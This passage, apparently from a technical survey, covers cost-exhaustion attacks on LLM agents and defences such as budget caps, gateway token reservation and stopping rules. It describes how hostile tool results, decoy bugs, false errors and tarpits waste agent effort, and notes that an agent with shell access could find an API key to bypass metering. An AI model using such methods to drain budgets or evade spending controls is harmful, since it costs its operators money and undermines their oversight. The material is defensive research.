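which means that x² leaves a remainder of A when divided by N. Suppose N is 21 and A is 5. The defender made 21 by multiplying 3 and 7, and knows that a square number divided by 3 always leaves a remainder of 0 or 1. Any number that leaves 5 when divided by 21 leaves 2 when divided by 3, so it can't be a square. The real N has more than 600 digits, and there is no known practical way to settle the question without its two prime factors.

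A poorly placed condition can be much easier to check. In Zhang and colleagues' published example, x depends on a 32-bit number, which has only about 4.3 billion possible values. An agent could try them all, probably within hours, without factoring N.

The researchers tested 70 vulnerable versions of 33 open-source projects and planted five decoys in each version. Claude Code searched every version with and without decoys, using each of five open-weight models, for up to three hours per run. The table shows the least and most affected models. The other three, Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, were in between on every measure.

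| Measure | GLM-5.3 | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in confirmed bugs | 38.7% | 60.4% |
| Output tokens spent on decoys | 30.6% | 51.5% |
| Running time spent on decoys (estimate) | 32.5% | 49.9% |
| Time lost in a full three-hour run | 59 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Cost per confirmed bug, if runs cost the same with and without decoys | 1.6 times normal | 2.5 times normal |

GLM-5.3, the model least affected by decoys, found the second-most bugs without them, but Zhang and colleagues found that skill alone didn't explain why decoys affected some models more than others.

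Warning Qwen3.8-Flash that there might be decoys helped it only partly. It still used about 30% of its output tokens on them and found 37.2% fewer bugs than it did with the same warning and no decoys. The warning also reduced the number of bugs it found in unaltered code, so a project might slow some attackers just by claiming to have decoys.

Agents sometimes keep pursuing a decoy after recognizing it. In one run, Qwen3.8-Flash suspected a red herring but kept returning to it and submitted five inputs that failed to trigger the supposed bug. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites another study in which agents kept acting on traps they said they had recognized.

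Some conditions of the experiment favoured the defender. The instructions banned fuzzers, which find bugs by trying huge numbers of inputs, but a real attacker could use them. The researchers also removed each project's version history. In a public project, an attacker could compare versions from before and after the decoys were added to see exactly which code was new. Each configuration ran only once, and the study left out Claude and GPT models because they refused the task.

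### When decoys pay for themselves

Decoys break even when the attacker has lost as much time as the defender spent on them. If the defender spends D minutes and each attack lasts T minutes, of which the agent wastes a share s, the break-even number of attacks is

n = D / (s · T)

Preparing the decoys for all 70 cases took 30 hours, or about 26 minutes per case. Inserting them took another 69 minutes per case, for a total of 95 minutes. The decoys waste 59 minutes of a three-hour attack with GLM-5.3, so the attacker's lost time exceeds the defender's setup time during the second attack. If a single project had to bear all 30 hours of preparation, this would take many more attacks.

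| Who bears the preparation | Defender's time | Attacks to break even, GLM-5.3 | Attacks to break even, Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 70 cases share it | 95 minutes | 2 | 2 |
| One project bears all of it | 1,869 minutes | 32 | 21 |

This calculation treats the defender's and attacker's hours as equally valuable. It leaves out upkeep, which could be considerable because the decoys made the source code 13.8% longer and developers have to work around them. It also assumes that every attack starts from scratch. An attacker who keeps notes loses time to each decoy only once, and an attacker whose agent drops weak leads sooner loses less time to each decoy.

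Breaking even also doesn't mean that the software is safe. An attacker using Qwen3.8-Flash could make up for the decoys by running at least 2.5 times as many searches, which a well-funded attacker might easily afford. The defender could instead spend the 95 minutes on about half of a three-hour bug search of its own. No attacker, whatever their budget, could then exploit any bug the defender found and fixed.

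### Endless pages for web crawlers

Website owners use decoys against crawlers, programs that follow links and copy pages, often to train AI models. Nepenthes, a free program released in January 2025, creates a decoy site known as a tarpit, where generated pages link only to more generated pages. According to the project's description, quoted in OSnews' *Nepenthes a dangerous tarpit to trap LLM crawlers*, each page stays the same on every visit so that it looks like an ordinary file, and the program adds a delay to slow the crawler.

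In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a similar program, Iocaine. Their test crawl of an ordinary site ended after 395 requests. On the Iocaine tarpit, the crawler reached their limit of 1,500 requests with 5,053 addresses still in its queue. A crawler that limits the number of pages it takes from each site would therefore lose little.

Some large crawlers apparently have very high limits. In *Feeding the Crawlers*, Silvers (2026) built a fictitious company's website with tens of billions of possible pages and did not slow or block visitors. The site served a billion requests in five months, including 248 million from Alibaba's Qwen crawler, 151 million from OpenAI's GPTBot and 63 million from Anthropic's ClaudeBot.

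A tarpit can also burden its owner. In this experiment, the Qwen crawler overwhelmed the server at one point. The one logged response that Silvers shows was about 23 kilobytes, so a billion responses of that size would total about 23 terabytes. Sending them would cost about $2,100 at an assumed price of 9 cents per gigabyte, though a supporter donated the hosting in this case. Cloud companies usually charge for data sent but not for data received, so the site's owner could pay more for the traffic than the crawler's owner does.

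Reading the pages with a language model costs an agent's owner far more than sending them costs the site. Sending one 23-kilobyte page costs about $0.000002 at that price. If the agent reads 2,500 tokens of it at $3 per million, its owner pays $0.0075, about 3,600 times as much. But an agent with a specific question would probably give up after a few pages, whereas a crawler may request millions.

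Some site owners use tarpits more to protect their servers than to hurt crawlers. The developer of Iocaine told Ars Technica that AI crawlers were using nearly all of his server's bandwidth (*AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*). *A pit full of rusty nails* describes another tarpit as needing at most 1 to 2 milliseconds per response and aiming to keep crawlers away from pages that take more resources to produce. Even if a tarpit cost the crawlers nothing, it could save money for a site they already visit heavily.

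Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) describes a less expensive version that the company offers site owners, with hidden links to AI-written pages generated in advance instead of on each visit. The pages contain real scientific facts, to avoid spreading misinformation. Cloudflare assumes that hardly any person would follow four of these links in a row, so it also uses them to identify bots. Cloudflare gives no figures for how much crawlers lose.

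### Honest visitors who get caught

Tarpits also catch crawlers that most site owners don't mind. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 495 different pages from a Nepenthes maze in Common Crawl, which many researchers use. The maze's owner hadn't asked crawlers to stay out of it. A search engine's crawler could get stuck in the same way, and the site might then lose its place in search results. Owners can reduce this risk by listing the maze in robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid, because well-behaved crawlers obey it.

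Cloudflare shows its decoy links only to suspected scrapers and exempts crawlers it has verified, but a small research project or a personal agent may not be verified. Cloudflare adds the bots it catches to a list of known bad actors, so misidentifying an agent once could also affect its access to other sites.

Hidden links may also confuse blind users, whose screen readers read pages aloud. WebMaze places some of its links off-screen, which is also how web developers hide text meant only for screen readers. One of the WebMaze researchers browsed the altered sites and noticed no difference, but that doesn't test how the sites sound through a screen reader. A developer can mark a link so that screen readers skip it, but scanners could then look for the mark and skip the link too.

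Mistaking a legitimate agent for a hostile one is more serious when a decoy does more than waste time. Some techniques in *Cloak, Honey, Trap* trick an agent into running the defender's code on the attacker's computer. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) warns that similar defences can count as hacking back. If the agent belonged to an honest security tester, the defender would have broken into an innocent person's computer.

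Fake bugs in source code affect everyone who searches it, including volunteers who would report what they found. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's researchers have reported more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in open-source projects. A project could give a list of its decoys to researchers it trusts, but anyone else would find fewer real bugs, leaving more of them unfixed.

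## Hard limits enforced outside the model

Attackers can limit their losses to decoys by making their agents give up sooner, and the owners of honest agents need a similar way to stop wasted work. A hostile tool result can influence what the model does next, so telling the model to be economical isn't enough. But the tool result can't change a spending counter that the host or provider keeps in ordinary software. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, monitors that read the text missed nearly every attack, while fixed caps limited the damage.

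### Why alerts and bills come too late

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes an accident from late 2025 in which two of a research system's four agents got stuck asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000. The team had no live cost monitoring and no spending limit.

An alert would have helped only if somebody had read it and stopped the agents. AWS re:Post's *Governing Amazon Bedrock costs* warns that "alerts alone do not stop spend" and advises pairing each budget with a control that does. Alerts also depend on billing data, which can be late. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, actual costs usually appear within a day but sometimes take longer.

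Hard limits also depend on up-to-date data. Google Cloud speeds up its spending caps by estimating costs from list prices instead of waiting for the final bill. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* still reports a delay of about ten minutes for the Gemini API, and the customer pays for anything spent in that time. One developer reported that charges rose by $200 in 20 minutes even after they had deleted every API key, though some of that may have been earlier use that Google reported late. At that rate, a ten-minute delay would cost $100.

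### Which providers stop spending

Limits that stop spending are now common, but some are recent. Google announced monthly spending caps for Gemini API projects in March 2026 (Stephen and Babar, 2026, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*).

OpenAI has changed its policy more than once. In May 2024, Willison (2024) welcomed a new monthly cap for projects, above which OpenAI would reject requests. A user in a later forum thread, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, complained that the budget had become a soft threshold and that requests continued past it. OpenAI's *Spend limits* now describes both soft thresholds and hard limits. A monthly amount becomes a hard limit only if the customer turns on a separate setting.

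Mistral AI's *Usage limits* and AWS's *Update spend limit* describe monthly limits as well. The table compares the five providers.

| Provider | What the monthly limit covers | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An organization or one project | API requests fail |
| Anthropic | An organization or one workspace | API requests fail |
| Google Cloud | One of four services in one project | New requests to that service fail |
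| Mistral AI | One workspace | API requests fail |
| AWS | One cloud project | AWS pauses the project's resources |

If an owner lifts a Google Cloud cap by hand to restore service, the cap won't trigger again that month unless the owner also raises the amount. Anthropic warns that a limit on an organization's default workspace may not count or stop some usage, including sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts. The organization-wide limit does cover that usage.

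Some companies put their own gateway, a program that every model request passes through, between their agents and the provider. A gateway can set limits for each developer or team, but it can also fail without anyone noticing. If a company sets a budget in the open-source gateway LiteLLM without connecting a database, the program logs one warning at startup and then blocks no requests, according to LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits*.

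Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes a gateway that lets requests through by default when its database is unreachable. The owner can make it refuse them instead, but then a database fault stops every developer's agent. The gateway also applies its company-wide cap to each person separately, so a $500 cap lets 100 developers spend $50,000 in total.

### Costs that a model cap misses

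A cap on model spending wouldn't have limited the server charges in the DN42 episode. It might have increased them, because once the cap stops the agent, there may be nothing left to shut the servers down. Twenty forgotten servers at an assumed $1 an hour each would cost $480 a day.

Google Cloud's spending caps cover only two ways of using its AI models and two services that run customers' programs on demand. Ordinary servers and storage stay on and keep incurring charges. Customers also keep paying any fixed fees they have committed to, according to IT Brief UK.

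The AWS limit covers more because it pauses resources in the project. AWS sends notices at 50, 75 and 90% of the limit, and can stop new resources from launching about seven days before it expects the project to reach the limit. An owner can also have it pause idle resources or the most expensive ones. Pausing the most expensive ones needs care, since the company's main website may be among them.

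An older open-source tool, Budget Controls for AWS, labels each resource with the action to take when the budget runs out. AWS lists three labels: inform, stop and terminate. The default is inform, so an owner who doesn't change it gets only a reminder.

Spending on paid tools is harder to limit. If an agent buys data or searches from another company, that company bills for them separately, and neither the model provider nor the cloud provider sees the charge. The host has to know each tool's price and count it against the budget, or the owner has to give the agent a prepaid account that can't spend more than its balance.

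### One budget for each run

A monthly cap also doesn't limit individual tasks. With a $500 cap, a runaway first task could spend all $500 and leave nothing for useful work that month. Microsoft built TokenOps, an open-source program, to limit each run separately. A run is one task, including all its model calls, tool calls and sub-agents.

TokenOps gives each run an identifier that follows it from program to program, and records every call in one shared ledger. Ordinary code then applies ten rules. Some limit the number of steps or simultaneous calls, and another stores an oversized tool result elsewhere and gives the model only a reference to it. No model takes part in these decisions, so instructions planted in a hostile page can't override them.

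Where possible, TokenOps adjusts an agent's run before stopping it. When the run has spent about 80% of its budget, TokenOps can switch to a cheaper model and tell the agent to answer with the information it has. If the next call could cost more than the remaining budget, TokenOps lowers the output limit or refuses the call. When the budget is gone, it stops the run until an operator resumes it.

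One rule detects when an agent repeats the same action and gets the same result. The looping tools built by Lee and colleagues would probably evade this rule, but the run would still reach its budget limit.

In an early version, a research agent and a summarizing agent shared a $2 budget but ran in separate processes, each with its own counter. Each counter was checked against the full $2, so the agents could together spend $4 while passing every check. Moving the counter into the shared ledger fixed the bug.

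In 27 test runs, TokenOps reduced the average cost from 6.8 cents without controls to 1.4 cents, and the share of runs that finished within the spending cap rose from 67% to 96%. A program that stops or redirects expensive runs should keep more of them within the cap, but this doesn't show that their answers were correct, which TokenOps doesn't check. The tests didn't include an attacker who knew the rules.

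### Reserving the cost before sending the call

Even a shared ledger can fail to enforce a spending cap if it records costs only after each call. According to its documentation, Anthropic's gateway compares a developer's past spending with the cap, sends the request, and adds the cost after the response arrives. If a developer with $1 left sends 20 requests at once and each costs 50 cents, all 20 could pass the check and cost $10 in total.

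A stricter gateway sets the money aside first:

1. It counts the input tokens and assumes that the model will write as much as the output cap allows. The result is the highest possible cost of the call. If the remaining budget can't cover it, the gateway doesn't send the call.
2. It reserves that amount, so that no other call can use it, and sends the request with the same output cap.
3. When the response arrives, it records the actual cost and returns the rest of the reservation to the budget.

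For a call with p input tokens and an output cap of m tokens, the reservation is

q = p · r_in + m · r_out

where r_in and r_out are again the prices per token. At every moment, the budget equals the money spent plus the money reserved plus the money still available.

Suppose a run has 50 cents left and two of its agents each want to make a call with 50,000 input tokens and an output cap of 10,000. At the $3 and $15 per million assumed earlier, each call could cost up to 30 cents, with 15 cents for input and up to 15 for output. If the gateway only compares each call with the balance, it allows both, and together they could cost 60 cents. If it reserves 30 cents for the first call, only 20 cents remain available and the second call has to wait.

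| Step | Spent | Reserved | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $0.00 | $0.00 | $0.50 |
| Gateway reserves $0.30 for call A | $0.00 | $0.30 | $0.20 |
| Call B needs $0.30 and waits | $0.00 | $0.30 | $0.20 |
| Call A writes only 2,000 tokens and costs $0.18 | $0.18 | $0.00 | $0.32 |
| Gateway reserves $0.30 for call B | $0.18 | $0.30 | $0.02 |
| Call B writes all 10,000 tokens and costs $0.30 | $0.48 | $0.00 | $0.02 |

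Both calls finish, and the run stays within its budget. The gateway must check the balance and make the reservation in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two calls could both pass the check before either reservation is recorded, which is the fault Khan reproduced.

By default, TokenOps reads a local copy of the ledger before each call and updates the shared total just after it, so simultaneous calls in different programs could still overspend. An owner who needs a strict limit has to set TokenOps to read the shared ledger before each call, which adds a short network delay.

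Reserving money for each call's maximum output limits how many calls a run can make at once. If the output cap is 64,000 tokens, each call reserves 96 cents for output that may end up costing a few cents, so a run with a $5 budget can make at most five calls at a time. A lower cap reserves less money per call but may cut off legitimate reasoning.

The gateway also has to handle calls whose outcome is unknown. If the connection breaks after the gateway has sent a request, the provider may still charge for it. A gateway that releases the reservation and tries again could pay twice, so it should keep the money reserved until it can confirm what happened.

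### Four checks before a tool result goes back to the model

A spending limit can stop any kind of waste, but only after an attacker has used up the whole budget. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang and colleagues add three earlier checks, which the host runs before it sends a tool result to the model. They tested three settings.

| Check | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input size, in tokens per turn | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
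| Growth since the previous call, in tokens | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Number of tool calls in a session | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Total cost | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

Other limits include a maximum of five tool-calling turns in a row at the moderate setting. The growth check also has a second condition, which is meant to catch sudden jumps in small tasks. At the moderate setting, it stops a session if the input grows in one step by more than 2,000 tokens and by more than three times the size of the first input.

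In the developer's search for a broken library, the legitimate page and the tool call that fetched it added 2,200 tokens to an initial input of 3,000, so the check would allow them. The hostile 50,000-token page would trigger the check before the third model call, saving about 17 cents but leaving the developer without an answer.

Zhang and colleagues replayed 41 recorded multi-turn attacks, and each of the three settings stopped all 41. Growth was nearly always the first sign of an attack. When they switched off the growth check in a smaller test of six attacks, five ran two to four turns longer and cost 4 to 15 times as much before another check stopped them.

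Replay is an easy test, because a recorded attacker can't react to the defence. The evaluation therefore also included seven attack sequences designed around the moderate limits, most of which kept their growth low. The checks stopped these too, after a cost of at most 10.5 cents. The cost could slightly exceed the 10-cent limit because the total-cost check adds up the bill after each call and doesn't reserve money beforehand. In live sessions, the checks stopped 23 of 25 attacks before the next model call, and a provider's limit on request size stopped the other two.

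The growth check at the moderate setting stopped only 2 of 1,050 honest runs, but those runs averaged about three turns, and their inputs probably stayed small. A single 25,000-token page of documentation would trigger the check. An agent that reads manuals or research papers would need a much higher threshold, or a host that shortens long results first.

The limit on calls did far worse. At the moderate setting, it interrupted all 60 honest tasks that needed 8 to 12 steps. A version that depended on how fast the input was growing interrupted none of them, but the 10-cent spending limit still stopped seven. A later version of the spending limit released more money as the agent made verified progress.

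The checks take a few microseconds, so speed is no reason to leave them out. Zhang and colleagues scanned 3,830 public repositories of MCP servers and related connection software, collected up to March 2026, for comparable safeguards. They found safeguards in 71 of them (1.9%). Of these, 67 had a single type of check, and none had all four.

The scan's result means that a host can't count on its tools to limit their own output or cost. An attacker running a hostile server would have no reason to add such limits anyway. The result doesn't show that 98% of agents are unprotected, because the scan searched for telltale patterns in code, mostly on the tool's side of the connection, and these checks belong in the host.

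### Budgets that a retry cannot renew

An attacker can sometimes get around a limit by making work restart, if each restart brings a fresh budget. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system in which restarting never adds to the budget.

The host divides the task into subtasks before the agent starts, and the agent can't add more. In a customer service task, for instance, the first subtask might be to find an order and the second to change its delivery address. The host sets each subtask's token budget only once, so an agent that retries, makes a new plan or restarts under another name has only the tokens that are left.

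To set the budgets, Chen and colleagues measured how many tokens benign runs needed, took a figure near the top of that range, and added 2%. They used one figure for all subtasks in a field, such as airline bookings, so an easy subtask gets about as much as a hard one. An attacker who targets an easy subtask can waste the tokens it doesn't need.

The host unlocks the next subtask only after checking the company's own records, rather than relying on the agent's claim that it has finished. For example, it checks whether the delivery address has changed. It then replaces the conversation so far with a short set of facts, which also stops earlier tool results from adding to later bills. All model and tool calls pass through a gateway that reserves tokens as described above and holds back each result until it has checked for unwanted side effects.

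If a subtask uses up its budget or gets stuck, the host can try to recover it using a separate pool that holds 10% of the run's total budget. A run with a million tokens therefore has 100,000 for recovery. The pool is never refilled, and it allows at most three recovery attempts per run. For each attempt, the host rebuilds the history from verified facts and leaves out the suspicious tool results.

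The researchers tested this on 127 simulated tasks, nearly all of them customer service for airlines, shops, phone companies and banks. They compared it with an agent that had the same list of subtasks but none of the new limits. Without an attack, the Qwen model completed 76% of the tasks and used about 180,000 tokens per task with either system.

The next table shows the heaviest version of each attack on the Qwen model. The fourth column leaves out the 179,400 tokens that an undefended task needed without any attack.

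| Attack | Tokens per task, undefended and defended | Reduction in all tokens | Reduction in extra tokens | Tasks completed, undefended and defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tool result with 512 KB of padding | 912,800 and about 211,000 | 76.9% | 96% | 3 points lower when defended |
| Up to four 128 KB texts added to the context | 274,700 and 212,800 | 22.5% | 65% | 57% and 43% |
| Up to four false timeout errors | 218,300 and 207,200 | 5.1% | 29% | 43% and 48% |

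The defence worked best against large tool results, where it cut the average cost of a task from about $2.74 to 63 cents, at $3 per million tokens. It cut the cost of error loops by only 5.1%, but the four short errors in the test added little cost to begin with. The result is therefore weak evidence about tools that return errors indefinitely, where a fixed budget should save far more.

Under the heaviest context attack, the defence saved 22.5% of the tokens, but the agent completed 43% of its tasks, compared with 57% without the defence. That would be a bad trade for many companies. The attacker's text presumably used up budgets that the agent needed for real work. With a second model, DeepSeek, the defence reduced token use by about 74%, 14% and 8% in the three attacks, but the success rate was lower with the defence than without it under the heaviest version of each.

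The recovery pool turned out to be essential. The figures below are averages over all strengths of each attack on the Qwen model.

| Attack | Success without recovery | Success with recovery | Share of the pool used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large tool results | 23% | 64% | 19% |
| Text added to the context | 21% | 58% | 39% |
| False errors | 31% | 55% | 32% |

Recovery raised success by 24 to 41 percentage points. The undefended agent still completed 57% of its tasks under the heaviest context attack, so strict budgets without recovery would have stopped far more work than the attack did. An owner who copies only the budgets from this design could therefore make their agent less available.

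### Sharing a budget among sub-agents

An agent that can create sub-agents could escape its limit by giving each one a new budget. To prevent this, Ye and Tan propose that the budgets of all sub-agents must add up to no more than the budget of the agent that created them. The same rule applies when a sub-agent creates sub-agents of its own.

Suppose the main agent has $10. It keeps $1 in reserve and gives three sub-agents $3 each. If one of them finishes after spending $1.20, the remaining $1.80 goes back to the reserve, leaving $2.80 for a sub-agent that needs more. If another creates five helpers, they share its $3. The total budget stays at $10 no matter how many agents a hostile page causes the system to start.

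Ye and Tan tested the rule on 50 research topics with three agents each and report no violations. In one run, however, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the system stopped it. The sub-agents' budgets had added up correctly, but the system counted each call's token use only after the call ended and couldn't interrupt a call in progress. Ye and Tan suggest a reserve of 10 to 15%, which on this experiment's total budget of 100,000 tokens would not quite have covered the overrun. Reserving the most tokens a call could use before starting it would have prevented the overrun.

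In another experiment, Ye and Tan limited coding agents to 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, and told the agents how much they had left. Average token use was 90% lower than for agents with no token limit and up to six rounds, and the share of problems solved fell from 60% to 53%. With only 70 problems, that drop could be due to chance or to the limits. The experiment didn't include an attacker, and it can't separate the effect of the limits from that of telling the agents about them.

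### What a hard limit guarantees

Chen and colleagues can guarantee that a run never exceeds its total budget only if the attacker doesn't control the host or the gateway and every model call goes through the gateway. The second condition means the agent can't have its own API key. A coding agent with a command line might find a key in a configuration file and call the provider directly, and the gateway wouldn't count the cost.

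The metering must also be accurate, which requires the provider to count input tokens the same way the gateway does and to enforce the output cap. If a call costs more than the gateway reserved, the system stops the run, but the owner already owes the money. The guarantee covers only model tokens. The gateway limits the number and duration of tool calls but doesn't track what paid tools charge.

To check independently that a task is complete, the host needs a trusted record of what has happened, such as an order database. It can then confirm, for example, that an address has changed. Many tasks, such as writing a research report, have no record that shows whether they are finished.

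Even a perfectly enforced spending limit on each run doesn't restrict the number of runs. Suppose an honest task costs 6 cents and the limit is 50 cents. A hostile page can waste at most 44 cents per run, but if 10,000 runs a day load that page, the owner loses up to $4,400 a day while every run stays within its limit. An attacker who can start runs, as on a public assistant, doesn't have to wait for the agent to find the page.

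Owners therefore need a second limit that covers many runs. A daily cap for the whole company works against any attack, though it can also stop all the agents at once. A cap for each user limits how much one person can waste by abusing a public assistant, at least until they open more accounts. A per-user cap hardly helps against a hostile page, because the page spreads the waste over many honest users who each lose less than 50 cents.

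In that case, it may be better for the host to record which website or tool server supplied text to each run that hit its limit, and suspend any source that keeps appearing. None of these studies tested this, and an attacker could move to a new address or try to get a legitimate site suspended. If this defense worked, though, a company that suspended the page after 20 stopped runs would lose about $9.

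## How an agent should ration effort

A hard limit caps the cost of a run, but an agent can still waste the whole budget within that limit. To avoid this, it needs a rule for deciding whether the next step is worth taking.

### Is the next step worth its cost?

AI researchers studied how an agent should ration effort long before language models. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013), a 1987 paper that appeared online much later, argues that a rough answer can be worth more than a complete analysis when delay is harmful. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) gives the example of a program that advises whether to put a 75-year-old woman on a ventilator after she suddenly has trouble breathing in intensive care. The program can improve its diagnosis by computing for longer, but if her lungs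 are failing, the delay could lead to a cardiac arrest. The paper defines the expected value of computation as the expected improvement in the result minus the loss caused by the extra computing.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a similar measure, the value of computation. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains, it takes into account all the later steps that the next one might lead to. A simpler version looks only one step ahead and continues while

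p · V > c

where p is the chance that the next step finishes the task, V is the value of the finished task and c is the cost of the step. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, warn that looking one step ahead tends to stop too early, because several steps together can be worthwhile when no single one is.

Suppose a task is worth $4 and each step costs 10 cents. If the agent believes that every step has a 5% chance of finishing the task, the next step has an expected gain of 20 cents, so the agent continues. It expects to need 20 steps, at a total cost of $2.

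### A tool that always promises progress

A hostile tool can defeat this rule by making the task look nearly finished at every step. If the agent keeps assuming that the next step has a 5% chance of finishing the task, it never stops. After 100 failed steps it has spent $10 on a $4 task, but the next step still seems to have an expected return of 20 cents and costs only 10. The agent is right to ignore the $10, which it can't get back, but wrong to keep the 5% estimate, because at that rate only about 6 tasks in 1,000 would fail 100 times in a row.

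A theorem by Hay and colleagues limits the average number of steps an agent takes under the best possible policy to the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a step. The same reasoning limits this task to 40 steps on average, since the result is worth only $4. But the theorem averages over what the agent believes could happen, and a hostile tool makes those beliefs false, so the agent can still exceed this limit.

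One repair is to lower the estimate after each failure. An agent that begins by treating every success rate as equally likely should estimate the chance after n failures as 1/(2 + n). A slightly more pessimistic agent, which starts as if it had already seen three failures, uses 1/(5 + n). It continues while

4 / (5 + n) > 0.10

and therefore stops after 35 failed steps, having spent $3.50.

This repair assumes that every step has the same unknown chance of success and that the starting estimate suits honest tasks. Even if both assumptions hold, the agent abandons about 10% of honest tasks. The first assumption fails for tasks such as long software builds, where 50 steps may pass without a visible result before the last one succeeds. The count must also continue without resetting. A tool that reported a breakthrough every 30 steps could lead the agent to restart from zero, so the host should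 keep the count.

### Handing over at the break-even point

The other repair doesn't require an estimate. It comes from the ski-rental problem, in which a skier who doesn't know how long the season will last can rent skis by the day or buy them. A skier who rents until the rent adds up to the purchase price and then buys never spends more than twice the lowest possible cost. *Learning-Augmented Ski Rental with Discrete Distributions* (2025) credits Karlin and colleagues with the proof that no fixed rule can guarantee a better factor.

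For an agent, taking another step is like renting, and handing the task to a person is like buying. If each step costs $0.10 and a handover costs $1, the agent hands over after ten failed steps. The total is then $2, twice the cost of handing over at once. Choosing the stopping point at random lowers this worst-case ratio to about 1.58 on average, but it raises the cost of tasks that would have finished quickly, because the agent sometimes hands them over too soon.

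The table compares the three rules. Its last column assumes that 1/(5 + n) is the right estimate for honest tasks.

| Rule | Failed steps before stopping | Cost of a hostile task | Honest tasks the agent finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 5% estimate | Never stops | No limit | All, eventually |
| Falling estimate | 35 | $3.50 | 90% |
| Break-even rule | 10 | $2.00, including the handover | 71%, and a person finishes the rest |

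The falling estimate would also lead the agent to stop earlier if a person could do the task for $1. Finishing would then save the owner $1 instead of earning $4, which justifies only five steps. The average honest task would cost 80 cents if the agent stopped after five steps and 82 cents under the break-even rule, so the owner would lose only 2 cents per task by doing without an estimate.

The break-even rule assumes that a person can always finish the task at a known price. An attacker can make this false by causing too many handovers. At five minutes each, 1,000 handovers a day would take 83 hours of staff time. The rule's guarantee also compares the agent's cost with the cost of handing over at once, not with the cost of refusing. If the request is junk, the cheapest response is to ignore it, and the ten steps and the handover are wasted.

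An agent could also forecast how many steps it still needs. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (2024) shows that a skier who fully trusts a forecast pays the minimum when it is right but can lose any amount when it is wrong. A safer rule lets the forecast move the stopping point only within set bounds. According to *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020), this rule costs the skier at most (1 + λ) times the minimum if the forecast is right and (1 + 1/λ) times the minimum if it is wrong. Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, and a lower value means the rule relies more on the forecast.

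With λ set to one half, the agent hands over after five steps if it expects a long task and after 20 if it expects to finish soon. A hostile tool that always makes the agent expect to finish soon raises the total cost from $2 to $3, so the owner risks an extra dollar by relying on a forecast that an attacker can influence.

### A budget for each source

Stopping rules deal with one task at a time, but the owner of a public assistant also has to divide a budget among its users. A cap for each user isn't enough, because an abuser can open more accounts. New users therefore need a small allowance each and a limit on what they can spend as a group. If the budget is $100 a day and new users get 5 cents each, up to $20 in total, an attacker would need 400 new accounts to use up the $20. Other new users would then lose access for the rest of the day, but established users would still have $80. The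 owner can raise a user's allowance after a few ordinary requests, but the increases should be gradual because patient attackers can build up a good record too.

When the attack comes from a hostile web page, usage has to be counted differently because the person who sent the request is honest. The host can count each tool result against the website or tool server that supplied it, and count its tokens again whenever a later call is billed for them. If an unfamiliar source is limited to 50,000 tokens per task, a 10,000-token result can stay in the context for five calls before the host has to shorten or remove it. The model's output is harder to assign to a source, since a long answer may draw on several.

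Several parties may want to set these budgets, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that the tightest limit always apply. The provider sets a ceiling for the account, the company divides the money among its applications, and a user can choose a lower limit for a task. Neither the company nor the user can raise a limit set above them.

An assistant can also save money by running its least expensive checks first. It can look for duplicate requests and verify the sender's account before it calls a model, then use a small model to screen what remains. Suppose 10,000 requests a day reach the small model, 3,000 of them are junk, and each would cost 20 cents to handle. Screening them at a tenth of a cent each costs $10, and catching half the junk saves $300. But if the screen also wrongly rejects 1% of the honest requests, 70 a day go unanswered, so their senders need a way to ask again.

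### Requests that carry a price

In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring a sender's computer to solve a puzzle tied to each email, which the recipient's computer could check almost instantly. If each puzzle took five seconds, someone who sends ten emails a day would hardly notice, but a spammer would need 58 days on one processor to send a million.

Puzzles suit email because an unwanted message costs its recipient very little, but an agent's work is expensive. If a processor rents for 4 cents an hour, a ten-second puzzle costs the sender about a hundredth of a cent. A puzzle would have to take five hours to match the cost of a 20-cent task, and an attacker using hijacked computers wouldn't pay for the processor time.

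A deposit can match the cost of the task. If the sender puts down 20 cents and gets it back when the request turns out to be ordinary, 10,000 junk requests would cost an attacker $2,000. But the company decides which requests are junk and also keeps the money, which can lead to disputes. Charging for every request avoids these disputes, though it makes honest users pay too.

These schemes are hardest on people who are poor or new. The same puzzle takes longer on an old phone than on a rented server. A deposit excludes anyone without a payment card, and a newcomer has no record that would justify waiving it. This is a strong objection to requiring a puzzle or deposit for every request. The objection is weaker if everyone gets a small free allowance and the company imposes these requirements only for heavier use, or only when the service is overloaded.

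Prices also don't deter attacks through web pages, because the honest user would pay the deposit, not the author of the hostile page.

### Budgets released on verified progress

A small first allowance can also work within a single task, if the host releases more money as the work advances. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 24 legitimate tasks with Mistral Small 4. Each task had ten milestones that the host could check for itself. One version of the agent had a fixed 10-cent cap. The other started with the same cap, but the host raised it to 13 cents after seven milestones and to 16 cents after all ten, when only the final answer remained.

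| Measure | Fixed cap | Released on progress |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Tasks the limit interrupted | 9 | 0 |
| Mean cost per task | $0.099 | $0.113 |
| Cost per completed task | $0.183 | $0.123 |

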